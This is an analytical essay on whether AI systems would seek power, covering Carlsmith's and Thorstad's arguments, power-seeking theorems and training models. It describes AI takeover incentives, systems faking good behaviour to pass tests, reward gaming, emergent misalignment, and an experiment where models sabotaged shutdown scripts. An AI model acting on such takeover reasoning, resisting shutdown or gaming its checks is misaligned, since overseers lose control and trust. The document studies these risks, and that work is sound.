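The argument is valid, and Sharadin accepts its first premise. Whether the second premise is true depends on what it is to promote a goal. One of the main accounts explains promotion in terms of probability, and the other in terms of fit between an action and a goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the premise and that accepting either one undermines the frightening conclusion.

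Bostrom's phrase about increasing the chances of a goal suggests a probabilistic account of promoting a goal, and such an account needs a point of comparison. Suppose a system runs a paperclip factory. Seizing the neighbouring steelworks may make the system more likely to meet its production target than doing nothing would, but less likely than ordering steel in the usual way, because people tend to notice such seizures. Whether the seizure promotes the goal therefore depends on which comparison we choose. To predict what the system will do, we need to compare the seizure with its best alternative, and the fact that steel is generally useful does not show that seizing the steelworks is the better option.

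Sharadin also points out that arguments of this form usually have cheerful conclusions. Kant, on one common reading, argued that people with limited abilities will sometimes need others' help whatever their goals are, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls used a similar idea to argue for principles of justice. Bostrom instead imagines a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with humans while its limited abilities made this useful, then turn on them once it was powerful enough to expect more decimals from destroying them.

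Sharadin's argument is a weaker objection to Carlsmith than to Bostrom, because Carlsmith doesn't claim that nearly every goal would give an agent a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources. If he could show that a particular kind of flawed system would do better by its own standards if it seized power, he would not need a general theory of promotion. And even if Bostrom's conclusion is true, an agent can have a reason to do something and much stronger reasons not to, as Thorstad does with robbing the bank.

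### Carlsmith's 2024 framework

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) tried to say when seeking power would be rational for an AI system, all things considered. He has since said that some of his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too amorphous. For simplicity, he focuses on the extreme case, in which a system tries to take over the world, but he thinks the same approach works for lesser forms of power-seeking, such as resisting shutdown.

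His first set of conditions concerns planning. The system must be able to plan, its plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to them long enough to carry them out. It must also consider taking over. Someone you ask to fetch coffee probably does not consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. A second set concerns goals. The system must care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful. Conquest would not help a system that had to deliver the coffee within five minutes and could not conquer the world that fast.

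Even if a system meets all these conditions, its overall incentives have to favour the attempt, and here Carlsmith lists five factors:

- how satisfied the system would be with its best option that does not involve a takeover;
- how much it would value the world that a successful takeover would bring about;
- how much it objects to what it would have to do on the way, as a person may want the money in a bank but refuse to steal it;
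- how likely it thinks it is to succeed;
- how much it would dislike trying and failing.

Several of his examples show how easily these factors could count against a takeover. You might be glad to receive a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not if you first had to destroy it with nuclear weapons. Or suppose you want to spend next week with your family and also to make one paperclip. Conquering the world would let you keep checking that you had made the paperclip, but it would mean a month away from home. Most people would stay with their family and accept a little uncertainty about the paperclip.

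Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument for AI risk, which he finds in Bostrom and in the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, depends heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. A system that powerful risks little by trying, and it can choose a method it has no objection to. Carlsmith thinks it is far less clear whether a system would try if takeover were difficult.

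One reader objected that Thorstad and others had already made this point against the 2021 report. Carlsmith agreed that they had raised related issues and added citations, but he pointed out that the report had not ignored incentives. In it, he compares AI systems with a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Bob's desire for money need not be a problem when you hire him, because you pay him, keep him out of your bank account, and can rely on the law to make theft unattractive. Carlsmith also warns in that passage that these protections might fail if Bob were much better at hacking or avoiding detection. The reader withdrew the charge.

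### A worked comparison

We can see where the two men disagree by putting numbers on a simple case. Imagine an AI system that runs a large company and cares more about the company's growth than its designers intended. It can stay within its authority, or it can try to seize control of the institutions that limit it. Give the first option a value of zero. Let *p* be its probability of success if it tries, *G* what it would gain by succeeding, *H* how much it minds the harm that a successful attempt would do to people, and *L* what it would lose by failing. Then

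value of trying = *p*(*G* − *H*) − (1 − *p*)*L*

This compresses Carlsmith's five factors into four. *G* measures the gain over the system's best peaceful option, so it shrinks if people give the system more of what it wants. *H* includes the system's objections to the methods and to leaving people powerless. The numbers below are invented, and each row after the first changes only one of them.

| Case | *p* | *G* | *H* | *L* | Value of trying |
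|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 100 | 30 | 50 | −26 |
| Success much likelier | 95% | 100 | 30 | 50 | +64 |
| Gain doubled | 20% | 200 | 30 | 50 | −6 |
| Failure costs nothing | 20% | 100 | 30 | 0 | +14 |
| No aversion to harm | 20% | 100 | 0 | 50 | −20 |
| Strong aversion to harm | 20% | 100 | 200 | 50 | −60 |

Goal Realization implies only that *G* is above zero, which is true in every row, including the four in which the system stays within its authority. Neither Thorstad nor Carlsmith disputes it.

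In the starting case, the system would try once its chance of success passed about 42%, the number that matters most to the classic argument as Carlsmith presents it. If it had nothing to lose by failing, a one-in-five chance would be enough. When the odds are poor, even a system that cares nothing about people leaves them alone, because it would lose too much by failing. So the protections that keep Bob honest could also restrain a badly misaligned system for as long as they worked.

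The last row is the bank robbery. When *H* is greater than *G*, the system would rather not succeed, so no probability of success makes the attempt worthwhile. A higher probability makes the attempt worse, and at 95% the value of trying falls from −60 to −97.5. Thorstad's example puts *p* close to 100% and sets aside the cost of failure, and he still refuses. He thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect AI systems to be so different from him that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. The main disagreement is therefore about whether *H* would be large enough to outweigh the gain.

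Carlsmith's framework includes the classic argument's answer to this, which is that a very capable system will have many ways to take over and can look for one that its scruples do not rule out. For instance, if its developers have taught it not to lie, it may find a way to mislead people that it doesn't consider lying. In the table's terms, greater ability would both raise *p* and lower *H*. People also can't make a system too inhibited without making it useless.

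This works much better against objections to particular methods than against an objection to the result. A system that objects to lying can look for a takeover plan without lies, but every takeover plan involves people losing control of their future. A system that objects to that would have to misunderstand what losing control means, or care about it too little, to go ahead. Carlsmith treats it as an open empirical question whether developers can reliably produce systems that care enough.

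The two also disagree about *p*, though less directly. Carlsmith assumes the system judges its own chances reasonably well. If Thorstad is right that humanity would almost never lose control permanently, even after a trillion dollars of damage, a system with good judgement would usually expect a bid for total control to fail. His 0.5% estimate for Disempowerment would then be a reason to expect fewer such bids, although smaller grabs for power might still look attractive.

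Carlsmith's 40% estimate for Disempowerment is a problem for him, because it suggests that takeover might well not be very easy. The estimate could reflect uncertainty between worlds where takeover is very easy and worlds where it is nearly impossible, but it leaves plenty of room for cases in between. For systems that could not take over very easily, Carlsmith says he knows of no very clean argument for expecting problematic power-seeking, only a list of challenges that becomes more worrying as takeover gets easier. In those cases, his 40% estimate for Alignment Difficulty depends much more on how hard it is to control a system's values and opportunities than on the usefulness of power.

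## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

A mathematical proof might provide the more positive argument that Thorstad asks for. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in many simple environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open. They infer that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown. A proof shows exactly which assumptions lead to power-seeking. Thorstad says that theorists turned to theorems because the informal arguments had failed to persuade people.

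Carlsmith's own argument about options in his report was informal, so none of its steps depends on a proof of this kind. If the theorems turn out to show little, his argument loses only a possible source of support.

### States, rewards and power

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing an agent that makes a series of choices. The world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives each state a reward, a number that the agent collects for every step it spends there.

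The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of the same reward now if γ is 0.5, and about nine-tenths if γ is 0.99. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy yields the largest possible total of discounted rewards.

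Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they work out how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the discounted total reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions *R*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets it just for being there. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

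Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and collects that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so the state's power is 1/2. If the agent can instead move freely among three states, it can go straight to the best one and stay there. The highest of three such random numbers is 3/4 on average, so each of the three states has a power of 3/4. Power in this sense need not involve money, influence or control over anybody.

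### The two theorems

Both theorems compare states by the options they give the agent. One state has at least as many options as another if, after we relabel some states, the agent could do everything from the first that it could do from the second. The room has more options than shutdown in this sense, because the agent could stay in one of the room's states forever, which after relabeling is the same as staying in the shutdown state, and it could also do other things.

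The first theorem is that, for most reward functions, states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer options. The second theorem concerns two actions that lead to separate regions, each of which the agent can reach only by taking that action. If the first region has at least as many options as the second, then for most reward functions the action leading to the first is at least as likely to be optimal.

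"Most" here refers to the possible ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the region with more options as favour the other. The proof pairs these versions up. Whenever shutdown has the best reward, swapping that reward with the reward of a state in the room gives a version that favours the room, so the versions that favour shutdown can't be a majority.

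The choice that gives an agent more power isn't by definition the better one. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which moving north gives the agent more power than moving north-east, but is a detour to most of the places it might want to go. With random rewards, north is the best move only a third of the time.

The argument about shutdown uses a related result about agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such an agent will tend not to stay for ever in any one state if it could settle in several others. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost ends the game for good, while the other moves leave thousands of possible futures open. The agent should therefore stay alive for most reward functions, even though most of those functions look nothing like Pac-Man's score.

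Real AI systems rarely behave optimally and often can't observe everything that matters. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the results to many imperfect ways of making decisions. The extended results require the decisions to be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices. They don't establish which goals agents will have.

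### A counting example

Suppose a very patient agent must choose between one shutdown state and the room of three states. Because it is so patient, only the reward of the state where it finally settles matters. We assign four different rewards to the four states at random. The shutdown state gets the highest reward in six of the 24 possible assignments, so shutdown is best in one out of four. If the room had 999 states, shutdown would be best in only one assignment out of a thousand.

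The agent's patience matters too. If it cared only about its next step and had to enter the room through one particular state, shutdown would be best half the time, because the room's other states would not affect its choice.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad objects that the theorems show at most that agents will tend to avoid shutdown. This would help to answer someone who says we could simply switch off a system that was trying to disempower humanity, but it gives us no reason to think a system would try to do so. For example, the three states in the room could each be a different way of watering a garden, and the agent would still choose shutdown only a quarter of the time.

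As the theorems define power, an agent gains it by putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals. Thorstad points out that those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But they add in the same discussion that they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power in their sense tends to disempower others.

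Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example in which one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. A group of friends is ordering a pizza, and they are all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings just by asking, so each has complete power over the pizza. He thinks power plausibly becomes at least partly competitive once agents want different things and refuse to give way, but he leaves the exact conditions for others to work out.

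This is also the best reply to Thorstad. If people control the off switch and the agent would do better by staying on, their goals conflict, and the agent has some reason to stop them from using the switch. Resisting shutdown, as some AI systems have done in experiments, can itself be misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. So the theorems are somewhat relevant to High-Impact Failures even if no system wants to rule anyone. They are much less relevant to Disempowerment, because an agent could protect its off switch without taking control of everything else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps partly because they care a little about their competitors' people.

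An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer to describing a catastrophe. As Thorstad explained in 2024, it divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to get the best total result. The agent will want to drain a region it is indifferent to if the resources would do more good elsewhere by its own standards, which would be very bad for any people living there. But Thorstad and Carlsmith's disagreement is about whether an AI system would care about the region where people live.

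### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that designers could easily remove the threat. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave. These states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the second theorem most reward functions favour going there.

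In the counting example, we can make the agent safe just by adding states to Dreamland. If Dreamland has twelve states, there are fifteen in total, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so Dreamland is best in 80% of assignments.

Anyone who accepts this result must also accept that the threat has an easy fix. The more natural response is that no sophisticated agent would be fooled, because it would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is very sympathetic to this response. But it implies that we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states, because what the agent does depends on which states it regards as different.

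| Safe option | Alternative | Safe option is best in |
|---|---|---|
| One shutdown state | Three states | 25% |
| One shutdown state | Three states the agent values equally | 50% |
| Twelve Dreamland states | Three states | 80% |
| Twelve Dreamland states the agent values equally | Three states | 25% |

A defender of the theorems can reply that the world outside Dreamland is more varied. A world without cancer and a world full of paperclips differ in ways that an agent might well care about, while counting twelve sheep is much like counting thirteen, and a system that wants to cure cancer would gain nothing from counting either number. This seems like common sense to me, but it assumes something about what agents are likely to want, and the theorems were supposed to work without such an assumption.

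### Shuffled rewards and trained agents

Thorstad's third objection is the most serious, because it applies to any argument that predicts behaviour by counting goals. An agent acts on the rewards it has, and what it would do if those rewards were shuffled doesn't affect its behaviour. The theorems are informative about real agents only if those agents could easily have ended up with the shuffled rewards instead.

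Thorstad imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and helping her is best in only six. That is one in four, the same fraction as for shutdown, yet nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a 75% chance of growing up to be a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would shrink the fraction without making him more dangerous.

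Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that some of the shuffled reward functions may be much more likely than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good one, but that the bad ones may still be hard to avoid. That may be true, but it is close to the Alignment Difficulty claim, and the theorems don't prove it. In 2024, Thorstad complained that results which assume almost nothing about the designers show at most that designers should use some judgement.

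He also complained then that such models represent AI agents as wise enough to take over the world but describe their minds with simple tools from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. This complaint is less convincing against the theorems, which concern what would be best for an agent with a given reward function, however sophisticated the agent is. It is a better reason to doubt that a fixed number for each state could capture everything such an agent cares about.

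In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, the DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to answer the objection about shuffled rewards by adding training to the model. They start from the fact that an agent's behaviour in training is usually compatible with more than one goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent could have learned to seek the coin or to reach the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

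Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent enters a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training has not settled the rewards of the new states, so we can shuffle those rewards among the states without changing how the agent behaved in training. If the agent is patient enough and can reach *n* states that it could keep revisiting, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals compatible with its training favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, this bound is three-quarters, as in the counting example.

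Shutdown is even less attractive in Krakovna and Kramar's model than in Turner's, because they count the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in Turner's model an agent that shuts down keeps collecting it forever. When γ is 0.99, a reward collected at every step is worth 100 times as much as the same reward collected once, so an agent would choose shutdown over staying in another state only if shutdown's reward were more than 100 times as large. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If every state except shutdown had a negative reward, a patient agent would choose to shut down.

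This improves on shuffling all the rewards because it explains why training might leave some of an agent's goals undetermined. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random from all the goals compatible with its training, which they list among the assumptions that need more study. By the same reasoning, someone who had learned not to rob old ladies in one town might do anything to old ladies in the next, but people usually carry what they have learned into new places. How well AI systems do this depends on the training method, and we can't determine it by counting the goals that training failed to rule out.

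Training might also favour power-seeking goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with broad misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards in training, which would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. If this is right, assuming that goals are chosen at random could lead us to underestimate the danger. But the argument applies only to a system that already has such goals, so we need separate evidence that a system would acquire them.

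### Desires chosen at random

Even if we choose an agent's desires at random, it is not obvious that the agent will seek power. In a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts random desires for the sake of argument, though he thinks it is fair to doubt that training would produce them. The published version, *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that a rational agent with random desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires, or that give it more choices later.

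These biases make some actions more likely than they would be if the agent picked at random, but they don't make any action certain. They also don't always favour survival. Gallow gives the example of an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent that was equally likely to prefer any plan would probably choose to play the first round.

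Gallow proved that an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. One critic of the draft objected that Gallow's models leave out the actions that matter, such as gaining resources or improving technology for later use, and that nearly all the best plans might still begin with improving technology. Gallow's result and the critic's point about the best plans can both be true, as the counting example shows. The agent is equally likely to prefer shutdown or any particular state in the room, but the room is the better choice three times out of four because it contains three of the four states.

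Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every decision an agent might face, and did not know what would happen in the critic's example. The agent would be somewhat biased towards gaining power because more plans begin that way, but biased against it if those plans left more to chance. So his result doesn't refute the claim that most goals favour gaining power in environments like ours, but it shows that we would have to describe the environment in some detail to establish it.

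*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by making no assumption about how likely different goals are. It argues that people's ability to override an agent is a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, given certain premises about the agent's persistence. But it leaves open how large that disadvantage is, and an agent might put up with a small one.

### When power is worth having

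Tarsney defends a more limited version of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and assumes almost nothing about which outcomes they prefer. He proves that if one option lets such an agent do everything a second option would and something else too, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra power would help with any goal at all, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

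Real choices are rarely like this, because gaining some options usually means giving up others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them and leave the rest equally likely, or make one of them three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one should rule that one out, which raises its chance of success from about 92% under the other choice to 100%. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome should make that one more likely, which gives it a 25% chance of success, compared with about 11% if it ruled out one of the others. We can't say which choice gives more power without knowing something about what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that this problem affects any general measure of power that would let us predict what agents will choose.

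Instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. Most agents in Tarsney's model would be tempted to seek such power unless they expected to do very well without it or to lose a great deal by seeking it. If even the most powerful agents could gain only limited power at great risk, instrumental convergence might be of little use in predicting what they would do. Carlsmith reached much the same conclusion in his 2024 framework, where the classic argument works best if takeover is very easy.

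Tarsney briefly considers agents that dislike power-seeking in itself. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the possibility of an aversion needn't change which choice is more likely. But we know something about the preferences of AI systems, because developers train them and can see how they behave. Tarsney accepts that these systems might predictably have values that make them reluctant to seek power. Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank are an aversion of this kind, and we can't learn from a theorem about random goals whether a trained system will share them.

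## How badly misaligned deployed systems would have to be

Whether an AI system would have scruples like Thorstad's depends largely on how its developers train it. The Alignment Difficulty premise is about what that training will produce. Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree most about this premise, to which Carlsmith assigns a probability of 40% and Thorstad 0.1%.

### What the premise compares

According to the Alignment Difficulty premise, it is much harder to build an APS system that would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it meets once deployed than to build one that would on some inputs but still looks attractive enough for somebody to deploy. The premise therefore requires both that alignment be hard and that people be tempted to deploy unsafe systems.

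Carlsmith is unsure about both halves. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many unsafe systems, and he expects fear of lawsuits, regulation and personal harm to deter people from deploying doubtful ones. A system might pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but only if it cares about what happens after the tests, has enough to gain from deployment and avoids getting caught. He calls this a fairly specific behaviour and does not know how common it would be. People could also deploy an unsafe system without being deceived by it, either because it is so profitable that managers overrate their ability to control it or because they expect a less careful competitor to go first.

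The premise sets a low bar for harm. Carlsmith says that not all misaligned power-seeking is particularly harmful, and gives Garfinkel's example of a robotic policeman that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys orders. He chose not to narrow his definition to exclude such cases. The next premise, High-Impact Failures, adds the requirement of a trillion dollars of damage.

### Why Carlsmith expects difficulty

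Carlsmith splits the task of making a system safe in practice into two parts. Developers have to give the system objectives that don't lead to misaligned power-seeking on some range of inputs, and people then have to keep the system's inputs within that range. The wider the range, the less people need to control its inputs.

Problems with objectives begin because developers can rarely reward exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy that usually goes with it. When people gave an AI system feedback on how well it grasped an object, it learned to move its hand so that it only looked as if it was grasping. Similarly, railway builders paid by the mile have a reason to lay unnecessary track. Carlsmith concedes that such faults are generally easy to fix in weak systems. But people want advanced AI partly because it can find solutions they would never think of, which makes it hard to foresee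 how a solution will depart from what they wanted.

Even a perfect measure of good behaviour might not be enough to produce an aligned system. In most current machine learning, developers in effect search through many possible systems for one that scores well, rather than writing its objectives themselves. The system they find may be pursuing something that merely correlated with a good score. The agent that ignored the coin in CoinRun is an example. In a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, creatures evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators, and became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them.

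Carlsmith says it is an open empirical question how often this will happen. A proxy may be simpler to learn than the real goal, or bring quicker feedback. Many different goals could also give a strategically aware system a reason to behave well in training, since good behaviour leads to deployment and more influence. But once systems are sophisticated enough to understand what their developers are measuring, the best performers might be the ones that pursue it for its own sake.

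Developers could instead limit what a system can do. A system that is very good at one kind of research but bad at hacking and persuasion would be less dangerous. One whose objectives extend only an hour ahead would have little use for power that takes a year to acquire. But people want long-term work done, such as running a factory, and companies have strong incentives to keep making their best systems more capable. A narrow system can also be dangerous if its one skill is breaking into computers and copying itself.

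Controlling a system's circumstances has similar limits. People can deny it internet access or penalise bad behaviour, much as a firm does with a contractor, but these protections have to improve as the system becomes more capable. It also helps to use the system in conditions similar to those in which it was tested. Carlsmith doubts that the conditions can be identical, because the world changes and a sophisticated system may notice when it has started to have real influence.

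Carlsmith's remaining worries are about finding faults before they cause harm. Engineers can predict how a bridge will behave because they understand the physics, whereas developers can train a system without knowing how it works. A system may also adapt to the tests it is given. The computer scientist Charles Ofria once tried to limit how fast his simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, he measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing until it was over. When he randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them still passed. Carlsmith is worried about systems that, unlike these organisms, would understand what they were doing. Mistakes could also be much harder to recover from than a plane crash, because a power-seeking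 system may become harder to stop as it gains power, like an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

Carlsmith still thinks the premise is more likely false than true. He finds the difficulty of practical alignment much harder to judge than that of full alignment. He thinks it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot, and he notes that fifty years is a long time in which to make progress.

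### Slight and catastrophic misalignment

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. By the usual definitions, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this would be no cause for worry. He argues that the case for catastrophe requires far worse misalignment, and he describes two ways a system could be that badly misaligned.

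He calls the first catastrophic underweighting, in which the system gives significantly less weight than it should to avoiding some kinds of human disempowerment. In the earlier worked comparison, this means that *H*, the system's aversion to the harm it would do, is too small. This is not always enough to cause disaster. If *H* should be 1,000 and is only 500, the system is badly flawed but still won't disempower people for a gain of 100.

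In the other, rapid swamping, the system values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering people. Suppose a medical system's aversion to taking control is worth a million points, and each patient cured is worth one point. If the system expects to cure two million more patients by taking control, the cures outweigh the aversion. Making the aversion ten times as strong would only raise the number of patients required. Limiting the total value of cures to less than a million points would prevent this, however many patients there were. So a system that strongly and sincerely objects to disempowering people can still be dangerous if nothing limits how much it values its other goals.

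These two kinds of misalignment are at the severe end of a range. The table lists them with some milder failures and the premise each would help establish.

| Degree of misalignment | Example | Premise it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless flaw | Slightly overvalues green tea | None |
| Local power-seeking | Disables its off switch to finish a job | Alignment Difficulty, if the fault is hard to prevent and people deploy the system anyway |
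| Grave harm to individuals | Lets somebody die so that it can keep running | High-Impact Failures, if enough systems do it |
| Acceptance of disempowerment | Would permanently take control from humanity | Disempowerment, if it could succeed |

Thorstad asks for evidence of the most extreme degree of misalignment, because his target is Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But Alignment Difficulty requires only local power-seeking. A system that disabled its off switch to finish a job would count towards the premise even if it would never try to rule anyone. Thorstad's point about degrees is therefore a better reason to doubt High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment than Alignment Difficulty.

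Thorstad could move his doubt to those later premises, but he would have to give them much lower probabilities. His credences of 30% and 0.5% give a combined probability of 0.15%. If he accepted Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment Difficulty and kept his overall estimate, that combined probability would have to fall to about one in 270,000.

### Literal-minded machines

Much of the fear about misspecified goals comes from stories about wishes. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compare the problem to King Midas, whose wish went wrong because it was granted literally. Thorstad quotes a modern version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living human tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials.

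Real systems have been misaligned in less alarming ways. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Developers who wanted another system to stack a red brick on a blue one rewarded it for the red brick's height, and it stood the red brick on end instead. A system can also pursue the wrong goal in a new setting even when it was rewarded for the right thing. When keys were plentiful, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to pick up shields as protection from monsters and kept picking them up where there were no monsters.

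Thorstad thinks examples like these are weak evidence about the systems that might threaten humanity. Many of them involve very simple agents trained only on their game. Language models are trained on text about nearly every subject, and any current one can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He expects systems to make fewer kinds of such errors, and to make them less often, as they become more capable and train in more varied environments, as happens with people. He says no known case of a misgeneralised goal comes close to the degree of failure that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

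To illustrate this, Thorstad informally tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best available. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed a range of sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up its research. It answered no, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without creating unnecessary harm. Thorstad concludes that the model understood that it should not pursue its stated goal at all costs. He also asked about collecting keys and ignoring the chests, and it rejected that too.

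The test is a fair answer to Russell's story, which depends on a machine clever enough to invent new treatments taking an instruction more literally than any competent assistant would. It is a weaker answer to Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 that the hard part is getting systems to pursue what we want for its own sake, rather than getting them to understand it. He expected capable systems to understand ideas such as helpfulness and obedience, since this would make them more capable. In his example, developers train a system to collect bananas in a world where success depends on understanding people. It might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever they rewarded it with bananas, while caring only about bananas.

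GPT-4o had nothing to gain in Thorstad's test and no way to infect anybody. Thorstad also named the terrible plan himself, so the model only had to recognise it as terrible. A system would refuse whether it cared about people or had only learned what they wanted to hear. Thorstad makes a similar point earlier in the paper, that a system that wished to disempower humanity would hardly help itself by telling us.

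Another experiment on GPT-4o shows how easily such answers can change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained the model further on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class on security.

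The GPT-4o result is a case of bad generalisation in a large language model, so Thorstad can't dismiss it as he dismisses the agent with the keys. After training on a few thousand bad examples, GPT-4o presumably retained information about what people consider wrong, but its stated goals changed. However, the researchers chose the harmful training data deliberately. The result also concerns only what the model says, and a model that says AI should enslave people may not be likely to try it.

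### From the evidence of 2023 to experiments on shutdown

The most important evidence is how systems behave when a goal gives them some reason to misbehave, and in 2023 there was little of it. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, a study for the research group AI Impacts, found no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, including one collection of more than 70 cases. She found little evidence of misgeneralised goals, and the known cases were open to interpretation and harmless in themselves.

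Most of Hadshar's clear examples came from toy environments, but a few deployed systems had done harm. One healthcare system used patients' predicted costs to measure how sick they were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The system was not seeking power, though. Hadshar noted that to cause a catastrophe, a badly specified goal would have to look harmless enough for people to deploy the system in an important role and then turn out to be extremely different from what they intended. These two conditions match the two halves of Alignment Difficulty. She knew of no catastrophic case.

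She also reported some early evidence against Thorstad's view that greater capability makes these problems smaller. Pan and colleagues (2022) gave agents misspecified goals and found that the more capable agents departed further from what the designers intended, sometimes suddenly. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that larger language models, and models with more training on human feedback, were more likely to flatter users and to express a desire for power. But the agents in the first study were not language models, and the models in the second only answered questions.

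Hadshar concluded that the evidence did not justify great confidence either that the existential risk from misaligned power-seeking is large or that it doesn't exist. She had interviewed six researchers, all of whom already worked on the risk, and most of them called the evidence at least somewhat speculative. But a sample like that can't justify Thorstad's near certainty, or a pessimist's.

Researchers have since tested language models in situations where a model could gain something by resisting people. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that the computer would shut down before it could finish. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown program to continue working. In some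 versions, a model did so up to 97% of the time, and some sabotage continued even when the instructions explicitly told the models not to interfere.

The results depended heavily on wording. Models resisted more when the prompt suggested that their survival was at stake. Surprisingly, they were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally set the rules, than when it came from the user.

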